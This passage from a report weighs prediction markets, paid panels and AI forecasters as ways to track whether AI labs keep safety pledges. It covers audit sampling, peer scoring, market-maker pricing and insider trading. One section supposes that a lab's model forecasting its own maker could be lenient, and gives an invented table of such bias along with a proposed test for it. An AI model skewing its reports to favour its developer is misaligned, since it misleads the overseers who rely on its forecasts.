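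Traders still have a reason to be honest. A trader who pays 20 cents for a breach contract that she values at 35 cents expects a profit of 15 cents if the sponsor settles every question. If the sponsor settles one in five, she expects 0.2 × 15 = 3 cents, because she gets her money back otherwise. In general, if the sponsor settles a fraction a of the questions, a trader who believes the probability is q and pays the price p expects to earn a(q − p). Reducing a shrinks the expected profit, but she still expects to gain by buying below 35 cents and to lose by buying above it. The market price should therefore be the same as if the sponsor settled every question.

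With the smaller profit, her expected return on the 20 cents falls from 75% to 15%, and she may not find it worth an afternoon of research. The sponsor can partly offset this by drawing the lots as soon as trading closes and, before the audits begin, refunding traders whose questions weren't drawn. With a forecasting panel, the sponsor can simply multiply the prizes for accuracy by five, and the budget stays the same because only a fifth of the questions pay.

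Random audits also increase the share of breaches that are proven. In the opening example, the contract was worth 6 cents because outsiders would discover only a fifth of breaches. If auditors catch 80% of the breaches they look for, the contract is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 cents, much closer to the true 30% chance of a breach.

The draw has to be random, however, because sending auditors where something looks wrong changes what the price measures. Suppose labs break 30 of 100 pledges, so a price that reflects the rate of broken pledges would be 30 cents. Warning signs appear for 40% of the broken pledges and 5% of the kept ones, and auditors investigate only those pledges and always reach the right answer. They will examine 12 broken pledges and 3.5 kept ones on average. If the sponsor refunds the other contracts, the fair price is 12 / 15.5 = 77 cents, because traders are now betting on whether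 a pledge is broken given that it looks suspicious. If unexamined contracts count as No instead, the fair price is 12 cents.

A lab can also bias the sample by refusing audits. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If a lab refused audits for half of its broken pledges and none of its kept ones, only 15 of the 85 pledges still open to audit would be broken, and the price would fall to about 18 cents. A sponsor should therefore get the lab's agreement to all the audits before trading opens, and publish every refusal. Auditors can also follow up suspicions, as long as these extra investigations do not affect which contracts pay.

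No lab has yet agreed to anything like this. The embedded evaluators come closest, but they negotiate their subjects with the lab in advance.

### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

If a lab refuses all audits, a sponsor can still use one of three methods that reward forecasters by comparing their answers with one another.

In reciprocal scoring, the sponsor divides forecasters into two groups and pays each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Forecasters can't talk to the other group, so the best way to guess its answer is usually to work out the truth and assume that its members will do the same. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this method on questions with known outcomes and found the forecasts about as accurate as those of people paid under an ordinary scoring rule. The paper also used it to estimate how many lives different COVID-19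 policies would save, which nobody can observe directly.

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters no reason to reveal what only they know. Suppose a forecaster has learned that a lab skipped its test and so puts the chance of a breach at 90%, but she expects the other group's median to be 20%. She can expect the best score by answering 20%. The method can summarize public evidence well, but the case for monitoring labs depends on drawing out private evidence.

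Self-resolving markets handle private knowledge better. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters state their probabilities one after another, each seeing all the earlier answers. The market has a fixed chance of ending after each answer. The last forecast is used as the outcome because the person who made it had the most information. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and those before them earn money if they moved the probability towards the last forecast.

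A forecaster who moves the probability from p to r scores f × ln(r/p) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)), where f is the final forecast and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose someone who knows about a skipped test raises the forecast from 20% to 50%. She gains about 0.29 points if later forecasters respond by raising it to a final 55%, but loses about 0.19 if they ignore her and return it to 20%.

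Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about what each person knows, nobody can gain more than a trivial amount by lying if everyone else is honest. This mathematical result doesn't show that the market works on real misconduct. The main weakness is that the market rewards persuasion. If only three people know whether a test took place, later forecasters cannot tell a genuine tip from a false rumor, and the final forecast may reflect whichever story was more convincing.

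Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), asks people what they saw instead of what they expect. For example, two reviewers might each read part of a lab's test records. There is a 30% chance that the lab rushed the test. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of seeing signs of rushing if the lab did rush, and a 10% chance if it did not. A reviewer who sees such signs should put the chance that the other will report them at 64%, and one who sees none should put it at 16%.

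The sponsor converts each reviewer's report into the corresponding forecast of what the other reviewer will report, then gives that forecast a Brier score, where lower is better. If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer who saw signs of rushing can expect a score of 0.23 for reporting them and 0.46 for hiding them. But if both agree to report no signs whatever they see, each scores 0.16² ≈ 0.03, far better than they could expect from honest reporting. Reviewers who want to stay on good terms with the lab would have a second reason to agree to this.

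The evidence is mixed. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed about 2,000 psychologists on questionable research practices, using a related method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Of those promised a larger charity donation for honest answers, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. This suggests that such payments can bring out admissions of misconduct, although nobody could check the answers. But *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) found that players of an online game often learned to coordinate on uninformative reports when peer prediction determined their pay, and were more honest when they received a fixed sum.

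These methods are therefore a fallback for pledges that no auditor can examine. Combining them with random audits would weaken the audits. If the sponsor settled a fifth of the questions on the facts and used reciprocal scoring for the others instead of refunding them, the forecaster who believes 90% and expects a median of 20% would get the best average Brier score by answering 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%. If the sponsor left the unaudited questions unscored, her best answer would be 90%.

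## Choosing between an open market, a paid panel and AI forecasters

A sponsor with a well-written question and a way to resolve it must then choose between an open market, a paid panel and AI forecasters. Nobody appears to have compared all three on questions about lab commitments, so the evidence has to come from politics, business and general forecasting tournaments.

### Markets against panels

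The largest experiment comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to either a prediction market or a "prediction poll", their term for a forecasting panel. Random assignment matters because people who choose to trade may know more than people who choose to answer surveys. Participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Traders competed on earnings, and poll members, working alone or in teams, competed on Brier scores.

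Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the result for poor calibration. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov puts the reduction in errors at 10–20%. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, when a warning about a lab's pledge would be most useful.

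Atanasov left open whether thousands of traders betting real money would have done better than the hundreds in the experiment. This is a fair reservation about election markets, but it matters less for markets on lab pledges, which have so far attracted few traders.

*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared market prices with probabilities stated by the same traders. Its 535 volunteers traded on 113 yes-or-no questions and had to state a probability before each order. On the Brier scale used so far, where lower is better, market prices scored 0.114 and the plain average of the stated probabilities scored 0.142. Weighting and adjusting the probabilities improved their score to 0.105. Their lead over the market could easily be chance (p = 0.15), but averaging the market price and the adjusted probabilities was significantly better than using the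 price alone. A sponsor who opens a market should therefore also ask each trader for a probability, which takes almost no extra effort.

Choosing accurate forecasters may matter more than choosing between markets and polls. *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes a follow-up study of 1,300 people and 147 questions. Markets with an automated market maker did about as well as the best polls. Using only the 2% of people who had been most accurate in an earlier year improved accuracy by about 14–18%, whichever method had identified them. The study recommends small elite crowds, which also reduce leaks of confidential information.

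Hanson accepts that a private manager might rely on a panel of elite forecasters, but worries that in public institutions, interested parties would pressure whoever decides which forecasters qualify. Panels that monitor AI labs could face the same problem, since a lab that helps pay for a panel might prefer members who trust it, and a campaign group might prefer members who don't. Choosing members by their published scores on past questions would leave less room for such pressure.

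### Combining five forecasts

Suppose 25 members of a panel have estimated the chance that a lab will release its next model without a system card. The method in Dana and colleagues keeps only the most recent fifth of the forecasts, here five. It gives each person a weight between 0.1 and 1 for past accuracy, then raises the weights to the fourth power so that the best forecasters count for much more.

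| Forecaster | Chance of a breach | Accuracy weight | Weight to the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| B | 20% | 0.9 | 0.656 |
| C | 40% | 0.7 | 0.240 |
| D | 60% | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| E | 10% | 0.3 | 0.008 |

Multiplying each forecast by its final weight and adding the results gives 0.566. Dividing that by the sum of the weights, 1.967, gives a weighted average of 29%, compared with a plain average of 32%.

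The last step, extremizing, pushes the result towards 0 or 1. The formula is pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), and Dana and colleagues set a to 2 based on an earlier year's data. Here it gives 0.29² / (0.29² + 0.71²), or about 14%. Extremizing makes sense because each person knows only part of the evidence. If several people with different evidence all lean towards No, their combined evidence supports No more strongly than any one person's does.

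That reasoning is weak for a panel of outsiders who have all read the same system cards and news reports, because their agreement adds little evidence. Cutting 29% to 14% could hide a warning. A sponsor should start with a = 1, which leaves the average unchanged, and raise it only if resolved questions about labs show that the panel's averages are too close to 50%. The median, 30% in this example, is a reasonable alternative that requires no track records.

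Weighting by past accuracy can suppress new information. Forecaster D has only 3% of the total weight. If D has just heard from a customer that the lab will launch before its system card is ready, D's forecast will barely change the combined forecast, even though D is the only panel member with real news. In a market, D could have more influence by betting more. A panel can reduce the problem by having members read one another's reasons and revise their forecasts before they are combined.

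### What happened when companies bet on their own deadlines

Companies have already asked their staff questions similar to whether a lab will finish its safety work on time. Siemens ran small markets on project deadlines in the 1990s. Google ran much larger markets, which *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied along with markets at Ford and Koch Industries.

Google sets company-wide goals each quarter, such as launching a product by a given date, and its forecasting markets covered more than 60% of them. Some of the other goals were too confidential to open to the whole staff, which would also be a problem at an AI lab. Employees traded with an artificial currency that earned them raffle tickets for $10,000 in prizes each quarter.

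Prices were roughly calibrated overall but overstated the chance that projects would finish on schedule. There was no significant optimistic bias in markets on product quality or on demand for Google's products. People working on a project, and their friends, made 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. The optimistic bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the period studied.

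Some employees may have bet on their own projects to impress managers. But others seem to have been sincerely hopeful, since optimistic contracts cost 3–4 percentage points more after a 2% rise in Google's share price. New hires were especially optimistic, perhaps because they mistook goals for forecasts. Google advised teams to set goals they would meet only 65% of the time. Anyone forecasting the goals in a lab's safety roadmap should find out whether the lab also expects to miss some of them.

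Ford's markets were about weekly sales and the appeal of new car features, not deadlines. The sales market's forecasts had a 25% lower mean squared error than those of the company's expert, although the sample was small (p = 0.104). The features market's forecasts were far too optimistic. Features with mixed support among employees never reached the required level of interest in focus groups. Koch's staff bet only on outside events, such as commodity prices and elections, and showed almost no bias.

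The contrast suggests that people are too hopeful about work their own company controls, though Koch's hand-picked traders and nearly five years of practice may also explain the difference. A lab's employees would bring private knowledge to a market on its safety deadlines, but at first the price would probably overstate the lab's chances of meeting them, so outsiders need to be able to bet against the employees.

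An anecdote from Google's markets also suggests that a bad forecast can prompt managers to act. For six quarters in a row, the company had failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, as traders had expected. At a company-wide meeting, another executive joked about the traders' pessimism and announced changes to the search. Google met the goal that quarter. But that executive wanted to meet the goal, and a lab that has quietly given up on a pledge may be less responsive.

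### How good AI forecasters have become

Metaculus has tested AI forecasters, or bots, against its paid professional forecasters since 2024. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the bots answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots based on their performance on other questions and combined their forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions.

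AI forecasters have quickly caught up with professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of bots with a team of professionals on a scale where 0 means they did equally well and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots made the team worse, with all 274 together scoring −12.08, so a sponsor should select AI forecasters as carefully as people.

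Results from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, point the same way but are harder to interpret. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the humans and AI systems having answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges the weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

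A further problem is that forecasters received the current market price on ForecastBench questions drawn from prediction markets and similar platforms, as Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line*. By 11 August, 442 of these forecasters had done worse than the price, and none had demonstrably beaten it. A new question about a minor pledge has no price to copy, so the Metaculus results are a better guide.

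Neither test was about safety commitments, and AI forecasters have two weaknesses that matter for forecasting those commitments. Many pledges apply only if a model crosses a capability threshold, so forecasting them means answering conditional questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts still think they are behind the top superforecasters. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Forecasters who expect models to cross thresholds later than they actually do will also underestimate the risk that a lab is unprepared when it happens.

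AI forecasters do give reasons for every answer. Under Metaculus' standard prompt, the model writes down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer before it gives a probability. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This could mislead a model when the question is whether a lab will publish a promised report, because "nothing changes" might mean that the lab keeps publishing reports as usual or that no new report appears. The question's background should include the lab's record on similar promises.

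### When a model forecasts its maker

If Claude forecasts whether Anthropic will keep a pledge, or GPT-6.2 does so for OpenAI, the company under scrutiny has built the forecaster. The company could make the model lenient on purpose, or by accident if the training data contain many of its own explanations for past lapses. Buying forecasts from an independent firm doesn't necessarily solve this, because the firm may use a lab's model. For example, GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus' spring tournament, used OpenAI's GPT-5 for some of its research.

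Nobody appears to have published a test for this bias in forecasts of lab conduct, but one would be easy to run. A sponsor would give models from several developers the same questions about several labs, with the same prompt and news summary. Metaculus already runs 65 bots on a shared prompt. The sponsor would seal the forecasts until the questions closed, then compare each model's errors across labs. The figures below are invented to show what bias would look like.

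| | 40 pledges by Lab A | 40 pledges by Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges broken | 20% | 25% |
| Average forecast of a breach, Lab A's model | 12% | 25% |
| Average forecast of a breach, Lab B's model | 21% | 16% |
| Average forecast of a breach, another company's model | 20% | 24% |

Lab A's model is accurate about Lab B but puts the chance that its own maker will break a pledge 8 points too low, and Lab B's model does the reverse. If Lab A's model were 8 points too low for both labs, it would just be too optimistic about pledges in general.

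Forty pledges are too few for a firm verdict from outcomes alone. If the true breach rate is 20%, chance typically moves the observed rate about 6 percentage points up or down. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates that about 350 resolved yes-or-no questions are needed to reliably detect an improvement of 0.02 in Brier score over a market price. Differences between models' forecasts on the same questions will show up sooner, because they don't depend on the outcomes. But a difference doesn't prove bias, since a model might know more about its maker than other models do, and outcomes are still needed to tell which model was right.

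Until someone runs such a test, a sponsor should leave each lab's own models out of forecasts about that lab. Rivals' models could be biased the other way, so the group should include a model from a company that none of the questions are about. This need not reduce accuracy much, since a DeepSeek model came fifth among Metaculus' 65 bots in the spring. The test needs repeating when labs release new models, because finding no bias in one version doesn't show that the next is unbiased.

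### Which method suits which commitment

The table compares the methods for this particular job. The entries on insiders and coverage are judgments.

| | Open market | Paid panel | AI forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good with enough informed traders, unreliable with few | At least as good as a market of similar people, if the sponsor weights the forecasts | About level with professionals on general questions, weaker on conditional ones |
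| Cost per question | A subsidy, unless the subject attracts traders | Up to thousands of dollars for superforecasters | Low |
| Reasons | None required | The sponsor can require them | Written for every forecast |
| Exposure to insiders | High; anonymous staff can profit | Low if members declare their ties | Low, but the labs build many of the models |
| Number of commitments | A few | Dozens | Hundreds, with frequent updates |

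Costs vary widely within each method. Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. Volunteers in the study by Dana and colleagues received a $250 gift card if they forecast at least 25 events, or at most $10 per person per event. Metaculus offered $50,000 in prizes for its spring bot tournament, which had 111 outside bots and 297 scored questions, or about $170 per question.

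AI forecasters are the best choice for promises to publish something by a set date, because there are too many of these promises for a panel to cover and most would attract few traders on an open market. AI forecasters can also check every day whether a lab has changed a deadline.

A panel is better for conditional releases and for predicting whether a lab will revise a pledge, because both require judgment about how the lab will interpret its own wording. It is also better for internal processes and resources, if an auditor will eventually publish a finding. Panelists can explain which missing evidence would change their minds, and the sponsor can tell the auditor.

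Open markets suit questions about pauses and major release dates, which attract enough traders and have public outcomes. Open markets are also the most likely of the three options to reveal what employees know, for better or worse. Schwarz found that long-running markets with heavier trading tended to be more accurate, which is a reason to fund one market well for a year-long pledge instead of opening ten small ones.

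A sponsor can also use the methods in sequence. Suppose it wants to monitor 200 pledges and a panel costs $2,000 per question. Sending them all to the panel would cost $400,000 per round. If AI forecasters screened all 200 and the panel examined only the 20 with the highest chance of a breach, the panel would cost $40,000. The sponsor should also have the panel examine ten pledges picked at random from the other 180, for another $20,000. If the panel finds several of those worrying, the AI screening is missing too much.

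## Funding a market and reading its price

A market on a lab's pledge will probably attract very few traders. Its sponsor can pay people to trade or run a program that always offers to trade, but either way the price needs careful interpretation, especially when the deadline is years away.

### Why few people trade on pledges

Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) divides traders in financial markets into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who profit from better analysis. Savers avoid prediction markets because one trader's gain is another's loss, whereas shares and bonds tend to grow in value. Gamblers want quick results. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a match in progress at a minor tournament.

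Without savers and gamblers to trade against, sharps can't earn much. Suppose a sharp believes a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents, but buying $100 worth pushes the price to 60 cents. She can expect to make at most $20, however long she spent on research.

The article's forecast that prediction markets would stay small was wrong. Kalshi and Polymarket passed $150 billion in total trades in April 2026, according to *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026). But trading is concentrated in a few subjects. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) found that sports, cryptocurrency and politics had the highest trading volume on Polymarket for most of the period it studied, with science well behind. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the largest 1% of Polymarket events attracted 64% of the volume.

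A contract on whether a lab will publish a report next spring offers gamblers little excitement. Outsiders may also fear that they are trading against someone who works at the lab, and so ask for a better price.

### Paying people to make offers

Anyone can read a public price for free, so the people who benefit from it have little reason to pay for it. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* suggests that AI labs, large technology companies and philanthropists should fund markets on AI's economic effects. Philanthropists are the better choice for funding markets on the labs' own pledges.

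A sponsor can seed a market by offering to trade on both sides with its own money, which it may lose, or by paying other people to make the offers. On Polymarket, a $1,000 deposit with a daily limit of $100 would pay for ten days of rewards, according to TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* The sponsor gets none of the money back.

The rewards go to traders who leave offers open near the current price. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* gives each share on offer a score of ((v − s)/v)², where s is the offer's distance from the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, and v is the greatest distance that qualifies. If v is 3 cents, an offer 1 cent from the midpoint scores 0.44 per share and an offer 2 cents away scores 0.11. When the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90, a trader must offer both to buy and to sell to earn anything. This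 rule would apply to markets on many pledges, because most breaches are unlikely.

Such rewards can work within minutes. Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* examined a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. In February 2026 a sponsor added about $70,000 in rewards. The amount on offer near the current price rose about 15-fold, and the number of traders making offers rose from 302 to 639.

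This shows that funding a market can increase its liquidity, but not that it can make the price more accurate. People had already traded $11.5 million on the contract, and they could learn little about the outcome through research. The reward was also more than twice the amount traded on Kalshi's AI safety pause market by early 2026.

Two papers based on simulated data suggest how far liquidity can help. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) predicts that professional traders will make trading cheaper and smoother before they make forecasts noticeably better. In *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), a score for market quality rose by 0.37 when liquidity was perfected first and by 0.09 when traders' information was perfected first. But better information added 0.33 once everything else was ideal, so a sponsor needs to attract people who know something about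 the lab as well as people who offer to trade. The same paper suggests spreading a fixed budget according to when evidence arrives, which for a system card would mean spending most of it around the model's release.

A sponsor should avoid paying for trading volume, because people can earn the rewards by trading with themselves. The US regulator recommends that exchanges watch for this, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026). Nobody knows how much sponsorship is enough to produce a good forecast.

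### How an automated market maker sets the price

An automated market maker removes the need to find another trader. The standard design comes from Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). The program sells YES shares, which pay $1 if the lab breaks its pledge, and NO shares, which pay $1 if it does not. It keeps a count of each, y and n, and calculates

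C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

A trader pays the difference between C after her purchase and C before it. The price of the next tiny fraction of a YES share is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

and the YES and NO prices always add up to $1. The sponsor chooses b, which sets the market's liquidity. The larger b is, the more shares a trader must buy to move the price.

Suppose b is $10,000. If both counts start at zero, the market opens at 50%. To open it at 10%, the sponsor starts the NO count at 21,972, although nobody has bought any shares yet.

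A trader who thinks the true chance of a breach is 30% will then buy YES shares until the price reaches 30 cents. She buys 13,499 shares for 10,000 × ln(0.9/0.7) = $2,513, or about 19 cents each. She makes a profit of $10,986 if the lab breaks its pledge and loses her $2,513 if it doesn't. Her expected profit, by her own estimate, is 0.3 × 10,986 − 0.7 × 2,513 = $1,537, which is her reward for correcting the price.

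The sponsor can lose at most b ln(1/p₀), where p₀ is the opening probability of the outcome that occurs. With b = $10,000, a market that opens at 50% can lose at most $10,000 × ln 2 = $6,931. If the market opens at a 10% probability that the lab breaks the pledge, the sponsor can lose up to $23,026 if the lab breaks it and up to $1,054 if the lab keeps it. The sponsor loses the full amount only if traders push the price almost all the way to the correct answer.

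Opening at 10% has a larger possible loss than opening at 50%, but it can still cost less on average. Hanson shows that a sponsor minimizes its expected cost by opening the market at its honest estimate. If 10% is right, the expected loss is at most 0.1 × $23,026 + 0.9 × $1,054 = $3,251, less than half the cost of opening at 50%. A sponsor with ten such markets would need about $230,000 in reserve but should expect to lose no more than about $33,000.

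Unlike rewards for open offers, this subsidy mainly pays for information. The sponsor's loss depends on how far traders move the price towards the truth, not on the number of traders. Hanson (2003) explained in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that the program can also work with a single trader, in which case it acts like the scoring rule for a panelist.

A small budget, however, buys little information. Suppose a sponsor can lose at most $2,000, the panel's assumed cost per question in the previous section. If the market opens at 10%, b can be no more than about $869. The trader who believes the probability is 30% could then expect to earn only $133, hardly enough for a day of research. Works in Progress argues that a single good forecasting team is usually cheaper than a subsidy, which has to pay a whole crowd. A subsidy makes most sense when people outside any panel are likely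 to know something important.

### How time distorts the price

Suppose a lab has a 2% chance of breaking a pledge in the next five years, and the contract pays only at the end. Traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, so a dollar in five years is worth 1/1.04⁵ = 82.2 cents today. A YES share is therefore worth 0.02 × 82.2 = 1.6 cents, and a NO share is worth 0.98 × 82.2 = 80.5 cents.

Buying YES is worthwhile only below 1.6 cents, and buying NO only below 80.5 cents, which is when YES costs more than 19.5 cents. Any YES price between about 1.6 and 19.5 cents can therefore persist, because no trader can expect to profit by buying either share and holding it to the end.

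A YES price of 10 cents appears to imply a risk five times the true level. A trader who knows this would have to pay 90 cents for a NO share and could expect to earn about 1.7% a year, less than half what she could get elsewhere. She might earn more by selling early if the YES price soon fell, but the next buyer would have to accept an even lower return.

An automated market maker doesn't solve this problem. If the sponsor opens the market at 10%, the price can stay there even when every trader knows the risk is 2%. Readers would then mistake the sponsor's opening guess for the market's forecast.

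A contract that is almost certain to pay can trade below its expected payout because traders have to wait for the money. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, studied such contracts on Polymarket. For months, a NO share on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 cost about 96 cents, although hardly anyone can have thought the chance was 4%. Across the contracts, traders appeared to require an average return of about 3–7% a year, depending on how it was estimated. Near-certain contracts tended to look more underpriced the longer they had to run, and adjusting prices for this return removed 48–88% of that tendency.

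The discount also shrinks as the deadline approaches, so the price of a breach contract can drift from 10 cents to 4 without any news. A reader might wrongly conclude that the lab had become more trustworthy.

The distortion can be small. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, simulated 400 markets with AI traders, on events with a true probability of 5% or 95%. When positions earned no interest, moving the outcome from four days to two years away increased the average pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points, while a theoretical model predicted about 6. This is consistent with the calculation above, which gives the largest error that could persist rather than the error to expect. But the simulated traders were given their information. People following a lab would have to look for it, and they have less reason to do so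 if they can't profit from it.

### What interest and shorter contracts change

Paying traders interest on their money reduces the cost of waiting. In Maresca's two-year markets, interest removed about 83% of the added error and raised the share of wealth that traders held in contracts from 17% to 62%.

Kalshi currently pays a variable rate of 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, down from 4.05% when it introduced the scheme in October 2024. Only US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250 qualify. In March 2026, Polymarket paid 4% on positions in 13 events, all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine, so a market on a lab's pledge would not have qualified.

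A sponsor can also replace one five-year contract with five one-year contracts, opening each when the previous one ends. The table shows the effect of both remedies if traders can earn 4% elsewhere and the 2% risk is spread evenly over the five years.

| Contract | True risk | YES prices that can persist |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, no interest | 2% | 1.6 to 19.5 cents |
| Five years, 3.5% interest | 2% | 2.0 to 4.3 cents |
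| One year, no interest | 0.4% | 0.4 to 4.2 cents |
| One year, 3.5% interest | 0.4% | 0.4 to 0.9 cents |

Shorter contracts narrow the range, but each one covers a smaller risk. Without interest, the price of a one-year contract could still overstate the risk tenfold. A sponsor who wants to forecast very unlikely breaches should therefore use a platform that pays interest or ask a panel, whose members have no money tied up.

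Splitting the question into the five outcomes proposed earlier makes less difference than it seems to. On some Polymarket questions, traders who hold NO shares on several outcomes can exchange them for cash and YES shares on the remaining outcomes. Gebele and Matthes found that these exchanges bring the price of each near-certain NO share closer to $1. But in the five-year example, the prices of the four outcomes other than "kept" could still total 19.5 cents.

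Time affects the price much less when the deadline is close and the outcome is in real doubt. For a 20% risk over six months, the price range without interest is only 19.6 to 21.6 cents.

### Conditional questions

Many pledges apply only if something else happens first. If a lab promises to publish a system card with its next model, the natural question is "If the model is released by June, will a system card appear the same day?" A bet on this question is a called-off bet, meaning it is void if the lab doesn't release the model by June.

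Making the contract conditional on release separates the chance that the lab releases the model from the chance that it breaks its promise when it does. Suppose an ordinary contract on "the lab releases the model by June without a same-day system card" trades at 12 cents. That price could reflect a 60% chance of release and a 20% chance that a release would lack the card, or a 15% chance of release and an 80% chance of a missing card. In the second case, the lab is much less likely to keep its promise if it releases the model.

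A sponsor can also calculate the conditional probability from two ordinary contracts. If a contract on a release by June trades at 60 cents and one on a release without a card trades at 12 cents, the probability that a release would lack a card is 12/60 = 20%. Small price errors matter more in this calculation. If the second price is wrong by 3 cents, the answer could be from 15% to 25%.

Hanson's market maker can handle the conditional bet directly. He proves that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on whether the card will be missing if the model is released changes that conditional probability but not the probability of release. Someone who knows about the lab's paperwork can therefore trade on that knowledge without changing the forecast of the launch date.

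A conditional price does not show what causes what. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, dynomight points out that conditional markets share the problems of observational studies. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels are less likely to die, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to exercise more, so a bettor should expect them to live longer even if vitamin D does nothing.

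The same can happen with outside audits. Suppose a lab is equally likely to be well or badly prepared for its next release, and outsiders can't tell which. A well-prepared lab has a 5% chance of breaking its pledge and a badly prepared one 35%, with or without an audit. A well-prepared lab has an 80% chance of agreeing to an audit and a badly prepared one 20%.

If the lab agrees to an audit, it is probably well prepared, and the chance of a breach is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35% = 11%. If it refuses, the chance is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 35% = 29%. Prices in two conditional markets could correctly match these chances, and a regulator might conclude from them that audits prevent most breaches, when in this example they prevent none. Conditional prices can therefore show that traders expect fewer breaches at audited labs, but not that traders expect audits to reduce breaches.

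This problem would disappear if auditors chose labs at random and the chosen labs could not refuse. A difference between the two prices would then reflect the audit's expected effect. For monitoring alone, the ordinary conditional price is enough, because a journalist who wants to know whether to expect a system card doesn't need to know why it might be missing.

### A checklist for reading a price

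1. Read the resolution criteria. The price covers only breaches that the resolver would discover and count.
2. Look at the current offers. As Maresca notes, Kalshi's displayed price comes from the last trade, which may be old, while Polymarket uses the midpoint between the best offers. If those offers are 4 and 16 cents, a displayed price of 10% is very uncertain.
3. Check how much money would move the price by 5 cents. If $50 is enough, the price may be one person's opinion.
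4. Allow for time. If traders give up a return of r a year and the contract has t years left, a YES price below 1 − 1/(1 + r)^t is compatible with no risk at all. At 4%, that limit is 3.8 cents for one year and 17.8 cents for five.
5. Look for news behind any change. A slow fall may only mean that the deadline is closer.
6. Check for a condition. A conditional price is a forecast for the case where the condition holds, not an estimate of what would happen if someone imposed it.

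## Dealing with what lab employees know

Lab employees could do the most to correct the price of a contract on whether their lab will keep a pledge. But they owe the lab confidentiality, and an employee who trades on what she knows could lose her job or face prosecution. Excluding employees deprives the market of the knowledge it was meant to draw out, but other traders can be driven away if employees are allowed to trade.

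### Suspicious bets on OpenAI

Some lab employees have probably made such trades already. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the executive Fidji Simo told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI did not reveal the employee's name or trades. Its policy forbids staff from using confidential information for personal gain.

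Wired also cited the data company Unusual Whales, which searched Polymarket's public ledger for suspicious bets on OpenAI. The company flagged 77 positions taken since March 2023 in 60 wallets (accounts identified only by an address), based on factors such as account age, trading history and bet size. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, traders using 13 wallets with no trading history staked $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after Sam Altman lost his job as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made more than $16,000, and the wallet was never used for another.

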